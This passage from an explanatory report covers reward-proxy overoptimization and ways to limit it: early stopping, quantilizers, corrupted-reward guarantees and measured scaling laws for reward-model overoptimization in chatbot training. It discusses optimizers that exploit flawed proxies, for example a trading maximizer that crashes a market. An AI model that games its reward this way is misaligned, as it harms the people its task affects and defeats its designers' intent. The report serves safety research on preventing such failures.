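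Stopping early gave this protection but lost a substantial share of the true reward. The table gives the share lost in each case, with ranges covering the two training methods.

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Decision problems with random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Branching trees | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Grid worlds | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Grid worlds with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36–37% |
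| Grid worlds with a cliff | 44% | 42–44% |

The averages include runs in which stopping early increased true reward. In most runs, true reward would not have fallen anyway, so stopping early could only lower its final value. Even among runs with a fall, stopping early helped on average only if true reward would otherwise have dropped by more than about a fifth of its full range. This figure comes from a line that Karwowski and colleagues fitted to widely scattered data. They recommend the method for cases where avoiding a fall is essential.

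They also give a formula for the most true reward that stopping can lose. Its proof assumes that true reward keeps rising at the rate of the path's first straight stretch. That rate can drop when the path reaches a face, so the formula is unreliable from then on.

Setting the limit on the angle too high only wastes reward, while setting it too low can lead to as much harm as not stopping at all. Experts who can judge the true reward in a sample of cases could help estimate the angle. Estimating visit counts in a large environment is resource-intensive and imprecise. Karwowski and colleagues suggest also using the threshold to decide when to collect more information about the true reward and update the proxy.

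### Choosing at random from the best options

A *quantilizer* limits optimization in another way, by choosing at random from the better options instead of taking the best one. Jessica Taylor devised it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a maximizer assigned to make money on the stock market, with no penalty for causing a crash.

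The designer supplies a base distribution, which gives the probability that some trusted process, such as a human trader, would take each action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected proxy value and keeps the highest-ranked ones whose probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. The formal definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also covers ties at the cutoff, where the tied actions share the remaining probability in proportion to their base probabilities.

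Keeping only a fraction q of the base distribution multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most 1/q, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the base distribution's expected harm. This holds for every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of, as long as harm can't be negative.

As an example made up for this report, suppose that one trading plan in 10,000 would crash the market. Profits are normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from their average, and a crash does harm equal to 1,000 standard deviations of profit. The table assumes the worst case, in which the plans that cause a crash are also the most profitable.

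| Fraction q | Expected profit | Chance of a crash | Expected harm | Profit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base distribution) | 0 | 0.01% | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1/2 | 0.80 | 0.02% | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 1/10 | 1.75 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1/100 | 2.67 | 1% | 10 | −7.33 |
| 1/1,000 | 3.37 | 10% | 100 | −96.6 |

Someone who watched only profits would want to keep lowering q. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that the designer has to find a trustworthy distribution, estimate its expected harm and choose how much risk to accept, and that accepting more risk seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. It adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to remain a quantilizer when it improves itself or builds other agents.

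*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a related guarantee for an agent whose reward signal is wrong in some states. The agent spreads its effort over many states that appear to give high reward, instead of staying in the one that looks best. Suppose 20 such states contribute equally to an average reported reward of 0.8. If two of them are corrupt and worth nothing, the true average is still at least 0.72. The guarantee is weaker when the agent can spend only a little of its time in high-reward states.

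A quantilizer avoids the 2020 theorem because it never takes an action that the base distribution rules out. If ordinary behavior never lets beauty fall below 1, neither does the quantilizer, however low the floor is. But the limit on harm applies to one choice. An agent that keeps the better half of its options at each of ten successive steps can make some sequences of actions 1,024 times as likely as before. For long tasks, the designer would have to apply q to whole plans, and a trustworthy distribution over whole plans is harder to find. (Both points are the report's own.)

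### Where measured curves turn down

Chatbot developers can find a stopping point by measurement. Their proxy is a reward model trained on people's comparisons between answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far one can optimize against such a model before the answers get worse.

Human judgments would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices. They then optimized language models from the GPT-3 series against these proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. They measured the distance d from the original model as the square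 root of the KL divergence, and found that these formulas fitted the gold score:

- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy model. By this report's calculation, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n sampling and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The table, also calculated for this report from the gold-score formulas, gives the gold score as a percentage of its peak when optimization stops too early or too late.

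| Distance d, relative to the peak | KL divergence, relative to the peak | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 3 | 9 | −300% | −30% |

A developer who stops at a quarter of the KL divergence where true utility peaks still gets most of the gain. With best-of-n sampling, continuing to four times that divergence loses all of it. A developer who is unsure where the peak is therefore has a reason to stop early.

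In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score peaked earlier with smaller proxy models. It peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both sizes of language model they compared, so a stopping point might carry over from a small language model to a larger one. A stopping point doesn't carry over between reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, because reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence for the same improvement. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though this result may depend on the training settings.

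*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the share of comparisons that the trained model won, with GPT-4 as the judge. The formula fitted about equally well with d in place of log d, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain.

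### How the stopping point depends on the data

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their theoretical model, answers have independent, normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation σ. If the proxy is trained on M comparisons and the policy may have a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain is at most

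σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons and proxy reaches this limit up to a constant factor. The divergence should therefore grow roughly with log(pM). A smaller divergence wastes information in the data, and a larger one adds risk without raising the limit.

The formula implies that data buys progress slowly. When pM is 1,000, the gain can't exceed 3.90σ. With a thousand times as much data, the limit is 5.39σ, only 38% higher. Ten times as much data justifies an increase of only about 2.3 in the KL divergence. (These figures are the report's own.)

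Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxy models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and one based on log M explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. Growth in proportion to M explained only 57%, which rules it out. The pattern persisted when random noise changed a third of the labels, although the fit was slightly worse. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the prediction with human preferences or by training a policy.

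They measured the height of the peak but not the fall after it, and their theory doesn't predict a fall. The proxy in their proof is the best estimate of gold reward that the data allow, and optimizing that estimate harder never lowers the expected gold reward. The falls that Gao and colleagues observed must therefore come from proxies worse than this ideal, for example ones that score unusual answers inaccurately.

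All these curves concern errors in a learned reward model, not attributes that a designer knowingly left out. Gao and colleagues see a resemblance to the 2020 model, since a learned proxy may also ignore features that matter. They add that their β term implies an unbounded loss in the limit, but this extends the fitted curve far beyond the data, which stop at a KL divergence of about 10 for best-of-n sampling. None of the experiments lowered the floor of an omitted attribute, and none showed an unlimited fall. A developer can use the curves to decide how long to train against a reward model, but they don't give a stopping point for a proxy that omits a known attribute. In that case, somebody has to monitor the attribute or limit its importance.
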